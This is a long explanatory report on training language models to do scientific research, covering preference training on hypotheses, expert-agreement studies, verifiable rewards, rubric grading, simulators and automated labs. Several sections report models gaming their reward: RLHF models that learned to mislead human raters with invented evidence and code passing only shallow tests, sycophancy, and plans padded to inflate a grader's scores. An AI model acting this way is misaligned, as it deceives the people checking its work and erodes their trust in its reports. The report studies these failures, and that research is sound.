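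Under these formulas, if raters choose the better hypothesis only half of the time, the best-fitting reward model gives good and bad hypotheses the same score, so training gets no useful signal. If they choose it 55% of the time, the fitted scores differ by about 0.2, compared with 2.2 at 90%. Adding raters can compensate for such a weak signal. A majority vote among about 160 people who were each right 55% of the time would be right about nine times in ten, but only if their errors were independent.

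Scientists in one field have read many of the same papers, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, they may all favour ideas that sound new. Adding raters then makes the reward model more confident in the shared mistake. The severity of this problem depends on how well experts' first judgements predict results, which researchers have measured.

### From rating to result

The best direct evidence comes from two linked studies at Stanford University. In the earlier one, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in language processing each wrote one idea on a topic such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from the agent.

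The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale, but found no clear difference in feasibility. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submitted ideas in the top 43% of their past ideas.

In these ratings, an idea's overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting the reviewer found it and 0.73 with its novelty, but only 0.10 with its feasibility. A reward model trained on the overall scores would therefore have strongly rewarded ideas that sounded exciting and given almost no weight to whether people could carry them out.

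In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn these ideas into finished projects. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it, so that 19 worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. A new group of experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

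| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and finished below the human ideas on every measure, although with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' did, a difference that is statistically significant on all four measures.

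When reviewers saw only the ideas, they often assumed the methods would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict," and scored it on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. When reviewers could see results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI ideas had also proposed evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers replaced it with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had described such a plan as a possible major contribution. Leaving out these six projects does not change the result.

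Selection may explain part of the fall. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, and a language model or one of the researchers then picked those that looked best. Ideas picked this way tend to look better than they are. The human writers submitted one idea each, without this selection. RLHF applies a similar selection to a model during training, so this explanation makes the finding more relevant to RLHF.

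Si and colleagues also compared each idea's score before and after it was carried out. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, so the initial ratings barely predicted which projects would turn out well. With only 24 AI ideas, however, the true correlation for them could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Each idea also had only a few noisy reviews, which would hide part of any real link. The study makes a strong link between ratings and results unlikely, at least for AI ideas, but a weak one is still possible. It covers only new ways of prompting language models, and the model it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old.

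The scores after execution are also human judgements, and the experts became more critical because they had more to look at. People may therefore be quite good judges of finished research. RLHF could in principle use their opinions, but each one required about 103 hours of someone's work.

### How far experts agree, and what they can predict

Reviewers also agree more when they can see results. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* randomly splits each idea's reviewers into two groups and checks how often the two groups agree on whether the idea belongs near the top or the bottom. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement was 56.1% among reviewers who saw only ideas. Among reviewers of complete papers, it was 66.0% in a 2021 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and 71.9% for papers about language models at another conference, ICLR, in 2024.

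Low agreement shows that at least some judgements are wrong, but people can also agree on a wrong answer. A stricter test is to ask people to predict a result that already exists. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. On pairs from language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, also did no better than chance on the full test set. But a GPT-4.1 model trained on about 6,000 such pairs with known outcomes, and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts saw and 77% of the full test set.

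This counts against using RLHF on hypotheses but is fairly encouraging for AI. The descriptions of the methods contained clues about which would perform better, and a model could learn to use them. However, it learned from recorded results and would have learned nothing from the experts' opinions on those pairs. Both methods in each pair also came from papers, so the test leaves out the many ideas that fail so badly that nobody publishes them.

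Current models choose experiments better when they receive results as they work. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, and under these conditions the best model it tested exceeds the expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite an analysis in which this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025. This evidence of rapid progress concerns choosing the next experiment after seeing the last result, which is a different skill from judging a proposal without any results.

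### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests the ability to judge research proposals before anyone has carried them out. It covers AI safety, where many questions concern future systems and so have no result to check against. The benchmark treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

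At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made after a discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals. The remaining 92 pairs make up the benchmark, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a researcher would agree with its answers on 77% of them. This is about as high as agreement among the raters who trained OpenAI's early chatbots. Careful collection can therefore produce judgements of research that are consistent enough for RLHF, but it requires discarding most of them.

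The discussions also showed why researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and ease differently. In 23%, the largest share, they had different expectations about facts that only an experiment could settle, such as how widely a technique would work.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this was only narrowly above chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. No other model clearly beat chance, including Claude Opus 5, which scored 85.6% on GDPval's public office tasks. Success at that kind of work therefore does not guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

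The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. They saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to dwell on this, yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on it. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. The models may have learned this tendency from RLHF, which rewards them for answering what someone asked, but that is a guess, because Baig and colleagues did not test models from before preference training.

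A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the reader also questions whether the models could search the web. This is a fair objection to treating the 77% as the limit of human judgement. It applies less to using the benchmark as a guide to RLHF, which needs thousands of judgements from raters who would seldom have longer than ten minutes for each.

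Other tests have found closer agreement between models and people. In *LigBench* (2026), several researchers with PhD-level expertise compared 100 random pairs of AI research ideas, and a model's choices matched theirs on 71% of pairs for overall rating, 73% for soundness and 79% for contribution. Differences are harder to see in TASTE, where one model wrote all of the proposals and repeated rounds of selection had already removed the obviously poor ones. A model may therefore be useful for rejecting weak ideas long before it can choose among good ones.

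### Training on a community's judgements

Researchers leave a large record of their preferences in their reviews, citations, and choices of what to work on next. Using this record is cheaper than hiring raters, and some of it reflects what happened after people tried an idea.

In experiments by Si's team, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at predicting past review decisions than at matching experts' judgments of new ideas. The team gave it pairs of conference submissions, rewritten as proposals, and asked which one the conference had accepted. It was right 71.4% of the time, but when the same ranker judged the new ideas in their study, it agreed with the expert reviewers only 53.3% of the time. The submissions described work that people had already done, and their reviews had been public for months before the model's release, so it may have seen some of them in training. *Measuring the Gap Between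 Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) discusses earlier research which found that model-written reviews, compared with those of experts, concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty.

Citations supply far more data. A method called RLCF uses them as a substitute for raters, and *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI papers, describes it as distilling "taste" from a community's citations. But citations may not measure the right thing. *TastyBench* tested whether leading models could predict, from summaries, which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models did poorly, and the paper suggests that citation speed may itself be a flawed proxy for good research. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable or its first author is famous. A model rewarded for citations could therefore learn to propose fashionable topics, which would raise its scores even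 if its ideas were no better.

A model can also learn from the papers that researchers go on to write. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, to write proposals that resemble later papers. Graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared 60 pairs of proposals, one from the trained model and one from a model that had only been prompted. They preferred the trained model's more often on every dimension. The training improved how proposals look to experts without anyone rating the model's answers.

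A comparison with proposals taken from published papers was also favourable, but it is weaker evidence. Three students judged each pair, and they were unanimous in only 5% to 12% of cases. If each had picked "better", "worse" or "equal" at random, they would have been unanimous 11% of the time.

Resembling later papers is also a doubtful goal for anyone who hopes for surprising discoveries. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well agents anticipate a field's later choices, notes that a proposal nobody followed up might still have been valuable. It therefore asked experts to make blind comparisons between AI proposals and human papers, neither of which matched later work. The experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This suggests that the AI proposals were lower in quality as well as different in taste, but the comparison may overstate the gap in quality.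 Somebody had carried out the idea in each human paper and thought the result worth releasing, while the AI proposals had not been through that selection.

In all these cases the model learns to predict approval, and the gains are also measured by approval. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* treats its score as a meaningful but incomplete proxy for a proposal's quality. Testing whether such training improves research would require carrying out proposals the model wrote before and after training, as Si's team did with ideas from humans and AI.

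### When answers become more persuasive

The main risks of training models on human approval were known before anyone tried it on scientific ideas. Three experiments from 2022 to 2024 demonstrated these risks, using models that are now old and tasks for which the researchers knew the right answer.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They approved more answers after RLHF, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

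The models had learned to make their answers look right. On the reading questions, they picked or invented supporting evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Some of their programs passed the simple tests that people tended to try but failed others, and the code was harder to read. Nobody had asked the models to deceive people, but the reward model scored them on approval, which was easier to get in these tasks than correctness.

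In the search model, RLHF trained the generator against the checker, which raised the checker's false-positive rate. Raters have even less to check in a hypothesis than in a short program, and language models are especially good at writing persuasive accounts of why a hypothesis should work.

The problem also appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Chen and colleagues' agents later reduced sycophancy in small models, but they used benchmarks that measured it directly, and measuring it that way requires knowing the right answer to the user's question.

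### When the reward model stops being a guide

A reward model can mislead even if the raters are perfect, because it only approximates their judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since a large study with people would have been very expensive, they used a big reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

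It rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. When a system picks the best of several answers, the gold reward follows a simple curve:

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and is the square root of the average drift penalty before multiplying by β. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at *d* = a/2b and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward rises and falls in a similar way, but the formula is slightly different.

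Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. The drift penalty gave no extra protection in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping early.

It would be hard to base a reward model for research on executed projects because they take so long to complete. At 103 hours per project, 2,000 comparisons between 4,000 different projects would take about 412,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of one person's full-time work. Reusing each project in several comparisons would reduce the total, and a modern pretrained model may need fewer examples. In machine learning, agents can now do much of the work. In a laboratory science, the estimate is more likely to be too low.

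Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index had a related weakness. It was too lenient with a newer model's work, although nobody had trained that model against it. A learned judge can thus become unreliable simply because the work it evaluates has changed, and new scientific ideas are by definition unlike earlier ones.

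### When answers become more alike

In theory, the optimal RLHF solution multiplies the probability of answers that raters like, so one would expect RLHF to reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. On summarising posts and following instructions, they compared versions of the same model trained only to imitate good answers with versions trained further with RLHF. RLHF made the models better at handling unfamiliar requests, but it also made repeated answers to the same request much more alike.

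This trade is usually good for a customer, who has little use for a second or third version of a refund email. But a search for hypotheses depends on variety, because a laboratory learns little more from testing ten versions of one idea than from testing one.

Si's team had an agent generate 4,000 ideas on each topic. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct by an automatic measure of similarity. Generating more ideas mostly produced more duplicates, as the search model predicts when a few answers have most of the probability.

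Asking several models for hypotheses helps less than one might hope. Bisht and colleagues gave twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, the full text of 50 papers on AI for materials and 52 in biology. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times for each paper. The researchers measured how many different ideas a set contained with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all items are identical and equals the number of items if they have nothing in common.

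| Ten hypotheses from | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Hypotheses about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. The score is higher in the last row, where the subjects differ, so the low numbers are not simply due to the measure rating all scientific sentences as similar.

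The result is consistent with a loss of variety from preference training, as Bisht and colleagues say, but their design cannot show that preference training caused it. All twelve models had been through post-training, and the experiment did not include versions from before that stage for comparison. The models had also learned from much of the same public text, which could lead them to produce the same ideas even without preference training. The prompt also encouraged similar answers, because it gave every model the same paper and asked for a hypothesis based on a gap that the paper identified. Scientists given those instructions might also have written similar hypotheses, but the experiment had no human group.

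An experiment designed like that of Kirk and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations. It would ask a single family of open models for hypotheses before and after preference training, and check when the variety disappears. If the base models already produced similar hypotheses, the shared training text or the task would be the more likely cause. The distinction matters because developers can change a training method much more easily than they can replace the scientific literature that models learn from.

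Bisht and colleagues point to methods from 2024 designed to match the full range of raters' opinions instead of the most common one, and suggest combining these methods with many expert raters. This could protect minority views among experts, but it would not produce ideas that none of the experts would have favoured, such as Shechtman's quasicrystals.

### Where preference training helps research

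RLHF most clearly helps with research tasks whose output a person can judge by reading it. A scientist can tell whether an explanation of a method is clear, whether a summary is faithful to a paper at hand, and whether an assistant followed instructions. These tasks are similar to the ones on which Ouyang and colleagues first showed that the method works. An agent also has to follow instructions to be of much use for anything else.

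Human preferences contain real information about some parts of a research plan, because an expert can spot a missing control or an impossible sample size in a written plan. Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is what one would expect if training works best on qualities that people can recognise in a written plan. It is weak evidence for RLHF in particular, because current models have also been trained extensively with verifiable rewards and with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer.

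The evidence suggests, however, that human feedback is a poor signal for choosing hypotheses that turn out to be true. Experts' ratings of ideas alone had little relation to how the projects turned out, and experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two published methods would perform better. RLHF could still help, because none of these studies trained a model on scientists' preferences between hypotheses and then tested whether more of its hypotheses held up. The experiment would be practical in machine learning, where agents can test proposals from models with and without this training in hours.

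## Experiments on training with automatic checks, simulators and laboratory results

Developers can also train a model for research without asking scientists which ideas they prefer. The training score can come from an answer key, a set of tests, written criteria that another model applies, a simulator, or a real experiment.

| Source of the score | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked | Cost of one check |
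|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or tests | The final answer, or how a program behaves on the tests | The reasoning behind the answer | Usually seconds of computing |
| Rubric applied by a model | Whether a written plan meets the listed requirements | Whether the plan works | A call to a language model |
| Simulator | Whether a prediction matches the simulated result | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong | Seconds to hours of computing |
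| Real experiment | What happens under the conditions tested | Other conditions, and why it happens | Minutes of computing in some machine-learning research; up to months in a laboratory |

### Answer keys and tests

The simplest verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, though *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that it allows for some differences in format.

A program can check a solution without a stored answer. In *RLVE* (2025), each training environment has one program that generates problems and another that scores solutions. For Sudoku, the scoring program tests whether the completed grid obeys the rules, so it accepts any valid solution. The generator can make problems harder, for example by lengthening a list that the model has to sort. These environments supply unlimited data as well as feedback, but only for problems whose rules someone can write as a program.

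### Scoring each step of a data analysis

Data analysis is a harder case, because the conclusion may be a plain yes or no that a model could guess. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, trained a model on data analysis with a system called SciDisco. It has 1,686 tasks built from public datasets, mostly in economics, medicine, biology and earth science. In each task, the model gets a hypothesis, the data and a place to run code. Each task also has a hidden evidence graph, which lists the steps of a sound analysis and which steps must come before others.

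In one task, the model has to test whether the number of flu-like illnesses in one age group helps to predict the total at a later date. It has to load the data, summarise it, pair each week's total with earlier figures, and fit a statistical model. It then has to run six checks, which include measuring how uncertain the estimate is and testing whether another method leads to the same conclusion. Including the final submission, there are 11 steps, and each accepted step earns 1/11 of the reward.

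A turn gets credit only if the code produces new evidence for exactly one step that is due, so repeating a step, skipping ahead or doing several steps at once gets none. The checker calculates the important figures from the run itself, so a model cannot get credit by printing the expected number.

Xu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to imitate 5,620 verified analyses. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. For example, if three of the eight attempts earned credit on their fourth turn, training made the fourth-turn actions in those three more likely and those in the other five less likely.

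On DataSciBench, a benchmark of data-science work, the success rate rose from 32.4% to 46.8% after imitation training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.5% when only whole runs were scored, and to 56.3% when each step was scored. Imitation therefore produced most of the gain. On DiscoveryBench, which compares a model's hypotheses with reference ones, the score rose from 20.0% to 35.2%, above GPT-5 Mini's 26.9%.

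The improvement was much smaller on DABStep, a benchmark of business analysis, where the score rose from 12.4% to 17.8%. A smaller model built for data analysis scored 38.9%. Xu and colleagues think this is because DABStep tasks often require operational analyses and reports, whereas their training tasks all involve testing a statistical hypothesis.

They also caution that accepted progress "is still a proxy for scientific quality", because it shows that a step was valid for the task, not that the model discovered anything. A language model proposed each hypothesis from a template, and a task entered the collection only after a reference analysis had run successfully. The partial credit therefore depends on a person or program having already done the analysis, as it did in Clay and colleagues' experiment with the equation. A sound analysis that matches no step in the graph earns no credit.

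Ten experts reviewed the rules for accepting steps but did not measure how often the checker accepts bad work. Its false-positive rate is therefore unknown, although this rate is very important in the theory of search.

### Rubrics for research plans

A plan for a study has no final answer to check until someone carries it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their scores from published papers instead:

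1. A language model reads a paper and writes down the problem its authors faced, without the solution. It also lists features that a good plan must have, and a second model keeps the best ten.
2. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, receives only the problem and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan against the ten items. An item counts only if the relevant part of the plan also breaks none of seven general rules, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.
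4. The reward is the share of items that count, less a penalty if the plan is too long. Without the limit, plans grew longer during training, since a longer plan is likely to cover more items.

Because the copy is given the rubric, it can grade plans that it could not have written. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, written by the model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They preferred its plans most often for meeting the stated requirements (77%), but less often for clarity about what to do (44%) and feasibility (36%), because the plans had become more complicated.

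The experts also expected the trained model's plan to produce better research results in 73% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were judging only the written text. Such judgements had little relation to results when researchers carried out ideas from humans and AI. The study is good evidence that rubrics improve the qualities an expert can see in a plan, but it did not test whether they improve the research.

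The grader also became less reliable as training went on. After about 120 steps, its scores kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to "an adversarial attack on the verifier". Goel and colleagues noticed the problem because they had a stronger grader to compare with. A company training the strongest model in the world would have no stronger grader, and would have to pay human experts to look for the same problem.

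### Simulators and the errors they teach

A simulator can score predictions about situations that nobody has written up. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) used one to make up for a shortage of physics questions. A program assembles a random scene from parts such as blocks and pulleys, and the physics engine MuJoCo calculates how it moves. The program then turns one recorded quantity, such as the speed of a block after three seconds, into a question. The model receives a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

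A model can get the right answer using the wrong physics. When a block slides on a movable wedge, for example, the model may treat the two as a single object and still get the right number. To find questions where this can happen, the program removes parts of the scene or joins them together, then reruns the simulation. If the answer does not change, it drops the question. This filter removed only about 15% of the questions, but the smallest model's score on olympiad problems rose from 5.7% to 13.2% with it and only to 7.1% without it.

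All five models that the researchers trained improved on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, by between 4.3 and 7.5 percentage points. The strongest model rose from 35.6% to 40.0%, which is only three or four more problems. Gains on other tests were sometimes larger. Qwen2.5-32B went from 34% to 52% on mechanics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It also solved a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star in four of eight attempts, up from none, although the simulator had no parts for building such a scene. Reinforcement learning was important to these gains. When the researchers instead trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 200,000 worked solutions by stronger models, its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%.

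A model rewarded for predicting a simulator's results learns the simulator's errors along with the physics. Suppose a simulator leaves out air resistance, so a ball lands at 100 metres in the simulation but at 80 metres in reality. The model is rewarded for answering 100 but not 80, and training on more such questions reinforces the mistake. Small random errors do less harm because they do not all push the model in the same direction.

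Prabhudesai and colleagues cut each recording at any sudden jump in acceleration, which can mean that a block has hit a pulley in a collision the question does not describe. This catches glitches, but it would miss a smooth and consistent error like the one about air resistance. They warn that simulators may contain assumptions that are false in the real world. Olympiad scores are unlikely to reveal such errors, because olympiad problems usually make the same simplifications, such as weightless strings and frictionless pulleys.

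Bisht and colleagues doubt that current AI systems can do autonomous science, but they recommend training them using simulations to check their output. However, a model trained on calculated stability could become very good at finding battery materials that look stable in the calculation but fail when researchers try to make them.

Cell biology has no short set of laws from which to build a simulator like MuJoCo, so *rbio1*, by Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, used one learned from data. The paper trained a model to answer questions about whether turning down one gene in a given cell type would change the activity of another. If a laboratory had already done the experiment, the result determined a reward of 1 or 0. Otherwise, the reward was a probability from a small neural network trained on other cell types.

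The researchers tested this on four types of cell, leaving out the experimental results for one type at a time. Models trained on the network's predictions for the missing type did about as well as models trained on real results from the other three, and found more of the true effects. Laboratory experiments were still necessary, since the network had been trained on their results. And if the network's predictions for the missing type are wrong, the model is rewarded for wrong answers.

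Istrate and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with a database of known gene functions. The model then found more true effects but also reported more false ones. Further training on experimental results corrected this. Training in the reverse order worked less well. This suggests using easy-to-run, approximate checks early in training and saving real measurements for the end.

### Reading results and training on them

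Experimental results can improve a model's answers when they are included in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. This does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so a new session without those results does not benefit from them. If developers instead use the results as scores in reinforcement learning, the weights change and the model can apply what it has learned to later problems.

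Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried both methods on two machine-learning problems, where software could code each idea and run the experiment. Models had to find a better way to train a small model in mathematics in one problem, and to shorten the training of a small language model in the other.

In the version with prompts, a model received the results of earlier ideas in each round and proposed 50 or 80 more, either combining the best ones or trying something new. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly higher than the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. Training time in the other problem fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. In a comparison using GPT-5, ideas proposed with access to earlier results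 were much better than the same number proposed without it.

Training the weights worked less well. The average idea from Qwen3-30B improved, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to code. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, ideas whose code failed scored zero, which would favour safe ideas over ambitious ones. A research group usually needs one excellent idea more than a higher average. The two methods are not exactly comparable, however, because the experiments with prompts used stronger models.

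Training on new laboratory results would also be extremely slow. Prabhudesai and colleagues' main training runs took 200 steps, and each step used answers from the model as updated by the previous step. If every step had to wait for a month-long synthesis, 200 steps would take almost 17 years. Using existing records avoids the wait, as it did for *rbio1*, but they can only score answers that someone has already tested.

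Records of failed experiments can be especially useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

### Loops with a real laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran one of the largest tests of a language model reading laboratory results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an attempt to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 read the results before designing the next round. The researchers do not describe training GPT-5 on these results, though they think there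 would be enough data for reinforcement learning.

The project ran for six rounds over six months, and the last three rounds took two months. According to OpenAI, it tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, 40% below the best published figure of $698, and the yield was 27% higher.

GPT-5 was not responsible for all of this improvement. A large gain came in the fourth round, when the staff gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the $698 recipe. They had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. Earlier, they had diluted some ingredients because repeated measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Smith and colleagues report no parallel run with a conventional optimisation program, so the project shows that the loop works but not how much GPT-5 contributed.

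Even a real experiment can be a proxy for results under other conditions. The robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, but the $422 figure comes from larger tubes, which probably let in more oxygen. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes and only 0.29 in the wells. Another recipe produced more in the wells, at 0.78 grams per litre, but less in the tubes. The result also depended on the protein. When the researchers used one of the new recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test.

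In the project's first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, which is a small piece of evidence that judging ideas in advance can miss good ones.

Controlled comparisons give mixed evidence on how well models use laboratory results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models chose which genes to test, and records of earlier gene-editing experiments supplied the outcomes. Models from several companies did better when they could see the outcomes of previous rounds than when they couldn't. But a system that switched from a language model to a specialised model after the early rounds learned more from the outcomes than language models alone did.

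Zeng and Luo (2026) found less benefit from language-model feedback when measurements were few (*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*). They replayed 36 sets of protein measurements, starting with 96 results and adding 96 in each of six rounds, roughly one laboratory plate at a time. The language model adjusted a specialised predictor and chose what to measure next. Some of its adjustments were better than none, but revising them after every round was not detectably better than keeping its first recommendation throughout. Giving the language model full control also did no better than random adjustments in the main comparison, although a small advantage remains possible.

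With only a few hundred results, the model's existing knowledge may matter more than what it learns from them. Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and updates a separate predictor after each batch of measurements. In *WeightLoop* (2026), programs use the accumulated measurements to correct the predictor's weights, and the corrected predictor selects the next experiments.

Biomedical research rarely gets as many results as the protein project did. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes feedback in the field as sparse, delayed and noisy, and calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

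### Whether the skill carries over

Slow feedback would matter less if models could learn to reason on problems with quick checks and apply that skill to problems without them. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for everyday conversation. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the score.

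| Training | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, scored by an answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Half mathematics and half conversation, scored by a reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| Conversation only, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable mathematics made the model much better at conversation, but only about half as good as training directly on conversation did. More checkable questions would probably not have closed the gap, because a similar model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%. Transfer was stronger in the other direction, as training on conversation without an answer key produced nearly all the improvement in mathematics that training on mathematics did.

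These results come from small models and single replies. Another language model judged the conversations, and it may have favoured the same qualities as the reward model. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that verifiable rewards are the only way to teach a model to reason.

Some evidence of transfer comes from tasks closer to research. When Goel and colleagues trained a model on medical research goals, its plans for machine learning research improved by 15%, which suggests that it had learned general habits of good planning. Other models graded the plans using rubrics, so the experiment shows transfer between fields but not whether the improved plans would lead to better results. Prabhudesai and colleagues' physics training also raised scores on two competition mathematics tests, by 1.7 and 4.4 points, but both tests have exact answers.

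The evidence on the other side includes SciDisco's small gain on business data, even though this work was checkable and of a fairly similar kind. The results from TASTE, where only one model narrowly beat chance, are more relevant to research, because developers have trained today's leading models extensively with verifiable rewards. The benchmark could have missed a modest improvement in judgement, but it should have shown a large one.

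## Case reports from mathematics and computing

In mathematics and computing, a computer can check new results as exactly as it checks training problems. For example, the same proof assistant can check a new proof and a textbook exercise. If fast, reliable feedback matters as much as the claim being tested implies, AI should do its best research in these fields.

Most of the evidence consists of reports of single successes, which show what a system can do but seldom how often it failed. The main exception is a large set of results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

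### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms in a way that resembles selective breeding. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) outlines the loop:

1. A person expresses the problem as code and supplies a scoring function, a program that gives each candidate a number.
2. Language models write many candidate programs.
3. The system scores the candidates and keeps the best.
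4. The models write variations on the survivors, and the loop repeats without supervision.

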